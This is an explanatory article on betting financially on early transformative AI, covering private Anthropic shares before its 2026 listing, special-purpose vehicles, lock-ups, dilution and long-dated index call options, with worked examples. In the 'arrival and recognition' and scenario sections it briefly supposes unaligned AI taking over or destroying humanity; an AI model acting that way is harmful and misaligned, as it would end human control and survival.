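# Ways to bet on early transformative AI other than buying listed shares

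## What a bet on early AI has to do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or that ends human control or survival. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who came across this definition misunderstood it. AI that raised world economic growth from 3% a year to 30% would easily count as transformative, while software that made every office worker 10% faster would fall well short, even though it would earn a fortune.

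A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to when transformative AI will arrive. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses a smoothed version of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known timelines, which gives a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The cumulative chance is about 45% by 2043. Someone who sees a 50% chance by 2030 has much shorter timelines.

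Some investors do have timelines that short and think market prices don't reflect them. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, by contrast, prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably use it to earn excess returns. These investors want a position that pays if they are right. The simplest way to get one is to buy shares in companies that make or use AI and are listed on a stock exchange.

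### Why listed shares are a blunt instrument

Much of what a shareholder in a big technology company owns has little to do with AI. Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7% of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which listed its own shares in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the listing price the two stakes together were worth more than $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. But each stake belongs to a company that also runs warehouses or sells advertising. If such a stake made up 5% of its owner's market value and Anthropic tripled in value, the owner's shares would rise by 10% if nothing else changed. In practice, other things would change. Both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI,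 so Anthropic's success could help some of their business and hurt the rest.

The gains may also go to companies whose shares the public cannot buy, and the company that profits most may not exist yet. Anthropic was the first major AI lab to go public (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). OpenAI was still private at the time, with a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

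*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this gap affects share prices. Chen, of the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the model, households fear that a sudden advance in AI will take away their income. They want to own the AI companies that would gain from it, but founders, early investors and future firms hold much of that equity. So households buy listed AI shares as a partial substitute and bid up the price. With a 1% chance of such an advance in each period, listed AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares do.

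There are ways for a listed AI company to disappoint its shareholders even if AI arrives on time. In a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues point out that a government might seize the profits of a truly transformative system, or that the developer might have promised to cap them, as OpenAI had at the time. They also note that a share's price is, very roughly, its future profits divided by the interest rate at which investors discount them:

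P = D/r

Early AI could raise both company profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If yearly profit per share goes from $5 to $10 while the discount rate goes from 5% to 15%, the share price falls from $100 to about $67.

The size of the payoff also matters. One dollar of shares buys one dollar of exposure, so if the shares double, the holder has two dollars. An investor who gives early AI a 50% chance, when market prices seem to imply 5%, might want far more than a doubling if they are right and accept losing the whole stake if they are wrong.

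Shares have still earned large returns at times. A commenter under the companion post noted that Nvidia, the chip designer, had risen about 161% in less than a year. One of the three co-authors, posting as tmychow, granted that shares could be a good way to make money from a bet on short AI timelines, even though they are poor evidence of what the market believes about AI.

### The basic terms

Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the amount of their own money invested. Someone who puts in $100 and borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares has a leverage of 2. If the shares rise 10%, the investor earns 20% on their own money before interest, and if the shares fall 50%, the investor loses all of it. Well before that point, the lender will usually make a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral backed by the threat of a forced sale.

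A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price (the strike) up to a set date. Say a share costs $100, and an investor pays a premium of $5 for the right to buy it at $150 within two years. If the share trades at $200 on the last day, the option is worth $50, ten times the premium, but if the share is at $150 or below, the option is worth nothing.

A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement to settle at a later date at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $100 and the asset trades at $120 on that date, the buyer gains $20 and the seller loses $20. Each side puts down only a deposit at the start, perhaps $10, so a future gives leverage without a loan.

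A short position gains when a price falls. The usual method is to borrow a share, sell it for $100, buy it back later for $70 and return it, which leaves $30 before fees. If the price rises to $180 instead, the loss is $80, and the potential loss is unlimited. Selling futures is another way to take a short position.

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. A bond that pays $105 in a year yields 5% at a price of $100 and 10% at $95.45. Price and yield move in opposite directions, so a short position in bonds is a bet on rising yields.

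Carry is what a position costs or earns each year if prices do not change. An investor who borrows $100 at 6% to hold shares with a 1% dividend has a carry of minus $5 a year.

The counterparty is the person or institution that must pay if a bet wins. If two friends bet $1,000 and the loser is bankrupt when payment is due, the winner may collect nothing. On a futures exchange, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment, so the winner depends on the clearing house rather than the losing trader.

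### Arrival and recognition

A bet that transformative AI will arrive is different from a bet that the market will recognise that it is coming. Market recognition, the point at which prices reflect an event, can happen before the event, after it, or never.

Suppose a position costs $100, lasts two years and pays $1,000 if the prices of AI-related assets jump before it ends. In one possible future, transformative AI arrives in year six, but a run of impressive models in year two persuades investors that it is coming. Prices jump, and the holder collects $1,000 four years before transformative AI exists. The holder would collect the same amount if those investors were wrong and it never arrived. In another future, transformative AI arrives in year three, but hardly anyone expects it, so prices stay flat in years one and two. The position expires and pays nothing, even though AI arrives three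 years earlier than in the first future.

At these prices, the position breaks even on average if the chance of a jump within two years is 10%. An investor might see a 60% chance of transformative AI within six years but only a 7% chance that markets will react within two. That investor would expect to get back $70 for every $100 spent. Buying a new position every two years would cover the full six years, but each new position would cost another $100.

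The early weeks of Covid-19 are a small example of how a bet can end too soon. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued on 26 January 2020 that people should worry about the virus, and the crash in the Dow Jones index of US shares began on 20 February. Commenters under *AGI and the EMH* agree fairly well on these dates, though they still disagree about whether the stock market was slow. A three-week bet on a crash, placed on the day of the post, would have ended a few days before the crash began.

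People who write about betting on AI often mean betting that markets will recognise its approach before it arrives, and the more careful ones say so. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy* considers a world in which AI automates large parts of the economy only in 2030, and argues that progress before then could make markets "wake up" years earlier. tmychow likewise suggests shorting US government bonds if you think that AI is near and that the market will realise this a meaningful time beforehand.

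Chow and colleagues consider the case where prices never correct because unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, destroys humanity overnight. They answer that anyone who declines to bet for this reason has to believe both that the takeover would be very fast and that markets are bad at absorbing information. That seems fair for a total loss without warning. Much weaker assumptions are needed for the milder case, in which the market recognizes what is coming a few months too late for a particular position.

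Some positions can pay off even if the market never recognizes that the bettor is right. Chow and colleagues imagine a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and who can borrow at zero interest. If this person borrows $10 today, they expect to repay $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay it. They benefit by spending the money now, whatever market prices do in the meantime. Similarly, the terms of a private wager on whether an event happens by a set date need not mention a market price.

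### Five questions for every instrument

1. Does it gain if AI comes early? The sum with profits and interest rates above is a reason to check, since there the company's profits doubled and its shares fell.
2. Must the market agree first, and by when? An option has a last day. A share does not, though its owner may have one.
3. What does waiting cost? A position that loses 5% of its value each year leaves about $74 of every $100 after six years, before anything has happened.
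4. Can a temporary loss end the position? At a leverage of 3, a fall of one third wipes out the investor's own money. The shares may go up tenfold afterwards, but the lender will have sold them. Chow and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposed trade: prices move the wrong way first, and the holder cannot keep the position going until they correct.
5. Can the holder collect the gain while money is still useful? The forum post *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on short timelines merely ties up capital until the capital loses its value, because the winner is by then either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. A failed counterparty would spoil the win in a more ordinary way.

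### Five scenarios

The answers depend on what sort of future turns up, and five sorts cover most of what investors in this area argue about.

In a broad boom, AI raises output quickly across the economy, people stay in control, and investors can see it happening. Such a boom may not benefit everyone. In the main numerical case of Chen's model, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so that household consumes 25% less. Dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level at listed AI companies and to 1.2 times at other listed companies.

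In a sudden advance that few foresee, AI becomes transformative before prices have moved much. Markets still exist afterwards and prices catch up quickly, as in the year-three case above. Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance for about four years, says in the discussion *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* that the choice of investments is likely to matter mainly when the advance is slow. That sounds right for an investor whose positions expire, but a patient holder of the right asset might still profit greatly from a sudden advance.

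An AI catastrophe ends human control or survival. Chow and colleagues assume that shares, like everything else, would then be worth nothing. But the catastrophe could come slowly enough for people to notice, and some prices would then move while there was still time to sell.

Under gradual progress, AI keeps improving and companies keep adopting it, but growth picks up slowly and transformative AI arrives late, if at all. Economists have a reason to expect growth to pick up slowly at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", in which a new general-purpose technology can require years of spending on reorganisation and training, much of it missing from the statistics, before measured gains appear. Somebody who bet on early AI in this scenario was wrong about timing and loses money mostly through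 carry, the cost of holding the position.

The remaining scenario is a collapse in AI investment. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) concludes that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that a firm may spend because it fears falling behind a rival, without having concluded that transformative AI is close, so the spending doesn't prove that the companies know something. Holding several kinds of AI asset might offer little protection in a collapse, because AI companies' cash flows may all depend on the same investment cycle and energy prices (*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, 2026).

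A forecast of early AI could be right even if investment collapsed. Spending could collapse in 2028 while research continued, and a boom could follow in 2031. An investor who had borrowed heavily might be right about the boom but lose all their money before it came.

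## Private shares: the case of Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Until then, the company chose its own shareholders, so investors who expected early AI and wanted a stake in the developer itself, rather than the small exposure that came with Amazon or Google shares, had to find a way in. Many did, or thought they had. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) warned that a lot of people, and perhaps some institutions, might believe they owned Anthropic shares when they didn't. A buyer of private shares therefore needs to establish whether the company recognises their ownership before considering any question about AI.

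### Ways in

The simplest way to buy shares in a private company is through a funding round, in which the company issues new shares and sells them to investors it has picked. These are mostly venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds, large asset managers and business partners. They usually get preferred shares, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company closes or is sold cheaply. The company records the buyer in its own register, so nobody disputes the purchase later. An institution that invests its own money pays no fee, but investors in a venture fund typically pay its managers about 2% a year and 20% of the profits. Individuals who weren't already clients of such a fund had almost no chance of taking part.

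Employees are another source of shares. Anthropic paid its staff partly in options, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that they held about 1.8 billion of them at an average exercise price of $2.91. Staff who want cash before a listing can sell in a tender offer, which the company organises for buyers it has approved, or look for a buyer themselves, often through a marketplace that charges a commission. US rules generally reserve such private sales for "accredited" investors, who need an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. Many startups keep the right to buy the shares themselves at the agreed price, and most require the board's approval for a transfer of ordinary shares. If the board refuses, the seller still owns the shares, and the buyer has to get the money back.

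A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to hold one investment. Outsiders buy shares in the vehicle, which holds, or claims to hold, a stake in the developer. They have no vote at the developer and no right to see its accounts, and they must wait for the vehicle's manager to sell the underlying shares. IPO Monitor's *Anthropic, PBC* (2026) had counted 16 filings with the US securities regulator by late May from vehicles tied to Anthropic shares. The organiser commonly takes an entry fee, a yearly fee and a fifth of any gain. Some vehicles involve what the finance newsletter OnlyCFO describes as "fees on top of fees on top of fees", because they own only a piece of another vehicle that charges its own fees.

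Anybody with a brokerage account can also buy shares in a listed fund that holds private shares. The fund charges a yearly fee and may hold its stake in the developer directly or through another vehicle. If the developer refuses to recognise that stake, the fund has to write it down and its shareholders bear the loss. Most such funds issue a fixed number of shares, so the share price can differ greatly from the value of the fund's holdings. Destiny Tech100, a fund of private technology companies, listed in New York in March 2024 and within weeks traded at many times the value of its holdings.

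A premium like that can cancel the whole gain from being right. Suppose a fund holds $10 of private shares for each of its own shares, and buyers pay $20. If the private shares double and the premium vanishes, the fund's shares still trade at $20, and the buyer has earned nothing. The premium may well vanish when the developer lists, because investors no longer need the fund to reach it. Someone who buys at a discount, paying $8 for $10 of assets, gains if the fund's share price moves closer to the value of its assets.

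Tokens and forward contracts are further removed from the shares. A token is a blockchain entry whose issuer promises it will follow the price of a share, though the issuer may not hold any shares to back the promise. Issuers often sell tokens in small amounts to people who could not qualify for a private sale, though usually outside the United States. In a forward contract, a current shareholder takes money now and promises to hand over shares later, typically after a listing. In both cases the buyer owns a claim on a counterparty. If the developer blocks the transfer, the buyer has only that claim and has already paid any fees.

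### The developers' warnings

When the broker Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI in mid-2025, OpenAI responded that the tokens were not equity. Later that July, OpenAI (2025) published a general notice that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. It said firms were selling interests in special-purpose vehicles, tokens and forwards, among other things, without permission. OpenAI warned buyers that a sale that gets around the restrictions would "carry no economic value to you" and said it intended to enforce the rules vigorously.

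In a notice first published in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that any sale of its preferred or ordinary shares without board approval is void, and that it doesn't let special-purpose vehicles acquire its stock at all. Its advice to anyone who receives an offer of even indirect exposure was to "assume that it is invalid".

In May the notice named eight trading platforms, including the well-known Forge and Hiive. Both replied that they handle only issuer-approved transfers. The May wording, which Quartz (2026) quotes, said that anyone selling Anthropic shares to the general public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless. Another version of the notice does not mention fraud and names only one firm, Unicorns Exchange. It adds that removing a firm from the list doesn't mean Anthropic recognises its products.

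Axios raises two difficulties Anthropic would face in enforcing these restrictions in court. First, under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a restriction that a company imposes after someone has bought shares binds that person only if they agree to it. Second, some vehicles sign a contract with an authorised holder, who keeps the shares and promises to pass on the proceeds. No shares are transferred, and a developer can hardly police contracts it never sees. Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight with small holders could have delayed the listing.

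The ban on special-purpose vehicles may not be complete. According to OnlyCFO, such vehicles apparently bought Anthropic stock when the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its stake through a court.

An investment can therefore still be worth something even if the transfer is void. Say someone pays $50,000 to a vehicle that has a contract with a former employee. This investor is betting on the employee, a stranger, as well as on Anthropic. At the listing the employee's shares are real, and if the employee is honest and solvent, the investor gets the money. If the employee has sold the same shares twice or refuses to pay, the investor can't ask Anthropic for anything and depends on the vehicle's manager to sue.

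### From $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion

Investors usually quote a private company's "post-money" valuation, the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. In its Series E round in March 2025, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) describes how odd that looked when Anthropic trailed OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before. Notable Capital, a venture firm that mostly backs young companies, put about 10% of the US portion of a fund of more than $1 billion into the round. It had never invested at such a high valuation in its 25 years.

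Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion by December 2025, according to Your AI Reference (2026). At the end of May 2026, the company closed a $65 billion Series H round at a $965 billion valuation. Its revenue also rose sharply, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

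Anthropic then priced its public offering at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had suggested. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the valuation at that price as $1.5 trillion. The company sold 980 million shares to the public, and seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes a count of 13.4 billion outstanding shares from the prospectus. At $83 each, those are worth $1.11 trillion, whereas a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. The difference is presumably shares that don't exist yet but probably will, through staff options, stock awards and convertible notes. Valuations in private rounds normally count most of these too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with $965 billion.

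The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. They closed the next day at $88.30. The following week they fell to $73.85, below the offering price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they closed at $121.04. Someone who bought at the first trade was down by a third within about a week, and was 9% ahead a week after that.

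### Three buyers

A company whose valuation rises 24-fold hasn't made its shareholders 24 times richer. It keeps issuing shares to new investors and to staff, so each old share becomes a smaller part of the whole. This is dilution, and it enters the return like this:

return multiple = (new valuation ÷ old valuation) × share of the original stake that remains

Between Series E and the offering, Anthropic's valuation rose 24.4-fold, from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion. Faisal estimates that the early investors made roughly 15 times their money. Dividing 15 by 24.4 gives 0.61, so dilution reduced their stake by about 39% in 20 months.

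Dilution for the other two buyers has to be assumed. Someone who bought at $965 billion in May 2026 was diluted mainly by the offering itself. The offering, the underwriters' extra shares and the sale to business partners came to at most 1.44 billion new shares out of about 18 billion, so this buyer kept roughly 92% of their original percentage stake. For someone who bought at $183 billion, 75% is a reasonable guess, between the figures for the earliest and latest buyers.

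Fees depend on the deal. The table shows pre-tax amounts for an outlay of $100, assuming the vehicle takes 10% at the start and 20% of the gain at the end.

| Buyer | Valuation at purchase | Owned directly, at $83 | Through one vehicle, at $83 | Owned directly, at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (March 2025) | $61.5 billion | $1,500 | $1,100 | $2,190 |
| Middle (late 2025) | $183 billion | $615 | $463 | $897 |
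| Late (May 2026) | $965 billion | $143 | $123 | $209 |

Fees matter much more to the late buyer than to the early buyer, who ends up with $1,100. If the vehicle had bought into a second vehicle with the same terms, only $81 of the late buyer's $100 would have gone into Anthropic shares, and at $83 a share the investor would have ended up with about $109. If the inner vehicle had also paid a fifth more than the price in the May round, the investor would have ended up with about $95, a loss even though Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half in six months. Late buyers tend to be the ones who pay such markups, because the company is widely known by then.

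### Waiting to sell

Most of these gains were still unrealised in December 2026. Before a listing, existing shareholders generally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some time afterwards. The usual period is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

Anthropic released its shares in stages instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff and directors other than the founders could sell from the first trading day, but only up to 10% of what the group held, or about 316 million shares. Further batches become eligible 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. MarketWatch puts these at 303 million shares on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion become eligible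 shortly after the company reports its results for 2026, and the rest in steps over the following year.

The public offering put only 1.127 billion shares into circulation, so the number of freely tradable shares will more than double by early February. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, thinks this could push the price down. The schedule has been public since the prospectus, though, and traders who expect many more shares in January have reason to sell in December. The shares rose strongly in the two weeks before the first large release. They will also join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will have to buy them. More than $800 billion of investments track it, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

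Under a lock-up, an investor betting on AI timelines profits only if the price is still high when the shares can be sold. Prices could jump in one month and fall back in the next, before a holder whose lock-up ends in the third month could sell. An investor in a special-purpose vehicle may wait even longer, until the manager sells the shares or distributes them.

### FTX sells in 2024

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, was an early owner of roughly 8% of Anthropic. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, FTX invested in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutions in 2024, before the listing, for $884 million. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the estate sold in more than one step.

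Without dilution, FTX's 8% stake would have been worth $120 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The 39% dilution of Series E investors' stakes would alone have reduced that to about $73 billion, and the shares Anthropic issued between the estate's sale and Series E would have reduced it further. Even if dilution had reduced the stake by two thirds, it would have been worth $40 billion at the offering price.

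The estate's managers had to repay creditors, and it wasn't their job to speculate on AI, so selling was a defensible choice. But the case shows that an investor who can't hold on to a good pick gains little from it. FTX's stake went to buyers with cash in 2024, when early transformative AI was arguably a better bet than it had been in 2021. Another investor had to sell an Anthropic stake in July 2026 because of borrowed money.

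### A bet on one firm

Anthropic's rise is good evidence that a private stake can pay enormously, but much weaker evidence that private stakes are a good way to bet on early transformative AI, because even if it arrives next year, some other company could be the one that gets rich.

Anthropic's own filing gives reasons to worry about this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as using AI to develop better AI faster, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic would still owe that money if customers moved to a better model from OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz called the third quarter of 2026 disappointing and said Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI and others, even though its revenue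 grew by 45% that quarter.

Anthropic's governance is another risk for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Each Class A share, the kind the public can buy, carries one vote. A single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. If Anthropic built a transformative system and its directors decided to go slowly or give much of the benefit away, ordinary shareholders could do little about it. Some people will think this arrangement is good for the world, but it could reduce a bettor's return.

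Suppose an investor in Anthropic gives early transformative AI a 60% chance and thinks that, if it comes, Anthropic has a one in three chance of profiting most. On these estimates, there is a 20% chance that both happen and a 40% chance that AI comes early but another company profits most.

People rarely discuss the developers that did less well. Inflection AI raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid for a licence to its models, and Inflection's investors reportedly got back little more than they had put in. Adept, an AI agent developer that had been valued at about $1 billion, lost its founders to Amazon a few months later in a similar deal. Both firms had well-known founders and hundreds of millions of dollars, and were working on the right technology. AI went on improving quickly, but neither investment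 would have paid off as a bet on early AI.

A fair test would count every developer that an investor might plausibly have chosen. Suppose an investor put $10 into each of ten developers. If one returned 15 times the money, three returned just what they cost and six returned nothing, the $100 would become $180. That is a decent result, though far below 15-fold, and it depends entirely on the winner being among the ten. Outsiders often can't ensure that, because a developer with more willing investors than it needs can turn strangers away. The private shares that are easiest to buy may therefore be the ones that better-informed investors have declined.

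### What is still private

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion. Before that, anyone who wanted to invest in xAI needed private shares. Axios described SpaceX's list of owners as reportedly "stuffed full" of special-purpose vehicles, which the company seemed not to mind. Now anybody can buy SpaceX shares through a broker, but they are mostly not a bet on xAI's models, since they also cover rockets and satellites. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that SpaceX joined the index under the same fast-track rules that will admit Anthropic. Many people with an index fund therefore already own a little of SpaceX without having made any decision about AI.

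Among the leading developers, OpenAI is the main one still private in December 2026. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. The restrictions on share transfers remain until OpenAI's planned listing, and an outsider has much the same choices as a buyer of Anthropic shares had in the spring.

OpenAI shares now offer a less attractive return than Anthropic's did to its early backers. If OpenAI went from its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion to a listing at $1.5 trillion, with 8% dilution along the way, $100 of shares owned directly would become about $110. The same $100 invested through the vehicle in the table would become $99.

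## Long-dated call options: a strategy proposed on LessWrong

Someone who can't get into a funding round, or doesn't want to bet on one developer, can buy call options on a whole stock index through an ordinary broker. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the user lc at the end of March 2024, proposes putting a sizable part of one's savings into calls that run for two or three years, with strikes 30–40% above the current price. If AI makes the stock market soar, the calls pay many times what they cost. Otherwise the money is lost, a risk lc considers acceptable.

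In the post's comments, lc named four call options, each with the latest expiry date lc could get. Two were three-year calls, one on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, at a strike price of $750, and one on QQQ, which tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, at $640. The other two were two-year calls, one on VTI, which holds nearly the whole US stock market, at $340, and one on SMH, a fund of chip companies, at $290.

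According to lc, option sellers rely too much on history. VTI had never risen by more than about 50% in a year, so they charged little for the right to profit from such a rise. They also didn't seem to talk about an AI boom. Nvidia's shares kept jumping after its quarterly results, as if investors were reacting to each quarter's revenue instead of forecasting the technology. When a commenter asked why hedge funds hadn't already corrected the prices, lc replied that correcting them would take more capital than any one fund has, and that nothing selects funds for skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

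The Nvidia argument is weak, because a share price that already included some chance of a boom would still rise when good results made the boom more likely. *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, a later post by another LessWrong user (Sapphire, 2025), gives better evidence by comparing option prices with the S&P 500's returns since 1927. With the index near 6,100, a commenter calculated that the price of a December 2028 call with a strike of 12,000 implied a 1.8% chance of profit, whereas the index had doubled within four years in 4.3% of past periods. That makes the call look cheap even without AI, but 4.3% is only about four periods out of 93, and the periods overlap.

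### What sets the price of a call

The standard tool for pricing options is the formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. For a call on an asset that pays no dividends, it is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the call's premium, which rises with the asset's price today, S, and falls as the strike, K, rises. The premium also rises with T, the time left in years, because the price has longer to move. A higher interest rate, r, raises the premium because the buyer pays the strike only at the end and can earn interest on the money until then. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the price is likely to swing in a year. Higher volatility raises the premium because the buyer gains from large rises but loses no more than the premium in a fall. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard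 bell curve falls below x.

For an asset priced at 100, with a strike of 150, two years to expiry, an interest rate of 4% and volatility of 30%, d₁ is −0.555 and d₂ is −0.979, so the premium is 28.94 − 22.67, or about 6.3. If volatility is 45% instead, the premium is about 14.2. Nobody can observe future volatility, so traders put the option's market price into the formula and solve for σ, which is called the implied volatility.

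The table shows what the call is worth on the day it expires. The break-even chance is the probability an outcome must have for the buyer to break even on average, ignoring interest and assuming the call pays in no other outcome.

| Asset ends at | Call pays | Multiple if it cost 6.3 | Break-even chance | Multiple if it cost 14.2 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
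| 200 | 50 | 7.9 | 13% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 250 | 100 | 15.9 | 6% | 7.0 | 14% |

If the share price has risen from 100 to 140 when the call expires, a shareholder has gained 40% and the buyer of the call has lost everything. The buyer needs a large rise, and the higher the price of the call, the more likely that rise has to be for the call to be worth buying.

The formula has no input for the asset's expected growth. An option seller can hold some of the asset, buying more as its price rises and selling some as it falls, to roughly cover what the buyer will be owed. The seller can therefore ignore the buyer's opinions about AI, as long as the price moves gradually enough for the seller to adjust the holding in time.

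### Would the formula miss a sudden jump?

Black and Scholes assumed that prices move in many small steps with constant volatility. At 30% volatility, their model gives the asset in the example only about a 1.5% chance of ending above 250. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that news about AI will send it to 250 within the two years, and otherwise agrees with the model. The investor would value the call at 0.9 × 6.3 for the case without a jump plus 0.1 × 100 × 0.92 for the jump, where 0.92 discounts the payoff by two years' interest. The total is about 14.9, more than twice the price.

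Option sellers know that prices jump, and they charge different implied volatilities for different strikes. When QQQ traded at $481.48, one of lc's commenters listed prices for calls on the fund expiring in January 2027. For a strike of $485, the formula gave $64.24 and sellers asked $77.40. For a strike of $720, it gave $9.70 and they asked $8.50. Relative to the formula, the calls with far-off strikes were the cheap ones, as lc had argued. Sellers had a reason to price them this way, because stock indexes have tended to fall suddenly and rise slowly.

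The way premiums grew with time suggests that in January 2025 sellers of far-off calls were charging for many ordinary movements adding up and very little for a sudden AI boom. Barro and Liao (2016) derived a formula for the price of far-off put options, which pay when the market falls, for when rare disasters are the main risk. The premium is then nearly proportional to the time left, because each extra year adds about the same chance of disaster. The formula fits prices of puts on the S&P 500 and similar indexes between 1983 and 2015. If sudden jumps upward dominated the price of far-off calls in the same way, a five-year call would cost about a quarter more than a four-year one. In Sapphire's rough summary of prices that month, an extra year doubled the cost.

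This means that shorter calls are better value for somebody who does expect a sudden jump. At 30% volatility, a one-year call with a strike of 150 costs only 1.9. If the chance of a jump to 250 is 5% each year, that call pays 5 on average, while the two-year call costs 6.3 and pays 10. Longer calls suit a rise that takes two or three years. That is closer to the "slow takeoff" lc had in mind, in which AI speeds up the economy gradually enough for companies to profit.

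### The cost of waiting

The buyer of a call can't lose more than the premium and never gets a margin call. If the asset drops by 40% in the first year and triples in the second, the buyer still holds the call and can profit, whereas an investor with borrowed money may have had to sell. Funds that combined options with borrowing, such as Situational Awareness, faced this danger. This protection from forced selling is why lc preferred options to futures, which lose money whenever the market falls. A later commenter thought that fears of an AI bubble had strengthened the case for options. Moontower Meta's *Using The TSLA Price Endgame To Understand Options* makes the same point about any share whose price rests on a small chance of an enormous gain and a large chance of a crash.

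In exchange, the call loses value while its holder waits. If the asset in the example is still at 100 after a year, the premium falls from 6.3 to 1.9, a loss of about 70%. Covering six years would take three two-year calls in succession, which cost about 19 in total if the asset stays at 100. Buying a new two-year call every year and selling the old one, so that at least a year always remains, costs about 26 over the same period.

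Renewal creates another problem if the asset rises steadily, because each new call has a higher strike price. An asset that grows 15% a year more than doubles in six years but rises only 32% in any two-year period, so a series of two-year calls with strikes 50% above the current price would never pay anything. lc wished for a contract that paid only if the market doubled in a single year, since it would cost less than one that also covered steady growth.

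Some investors can go longer without renewing by buying options on the S&P 500 index itself, known as SPX options. These ran to December 2030 when Sapphire wrote, although the 2030 contracts had only just appeared and hardly traded. Buyers offer much less than sellers ask for such distant contracts, so a buyer who accepts the asking price can lose a good deal at once. US investors also pay tax on SPX options every year as if they had sold them on 31 December, a rule that doesn't apply to SPY options.

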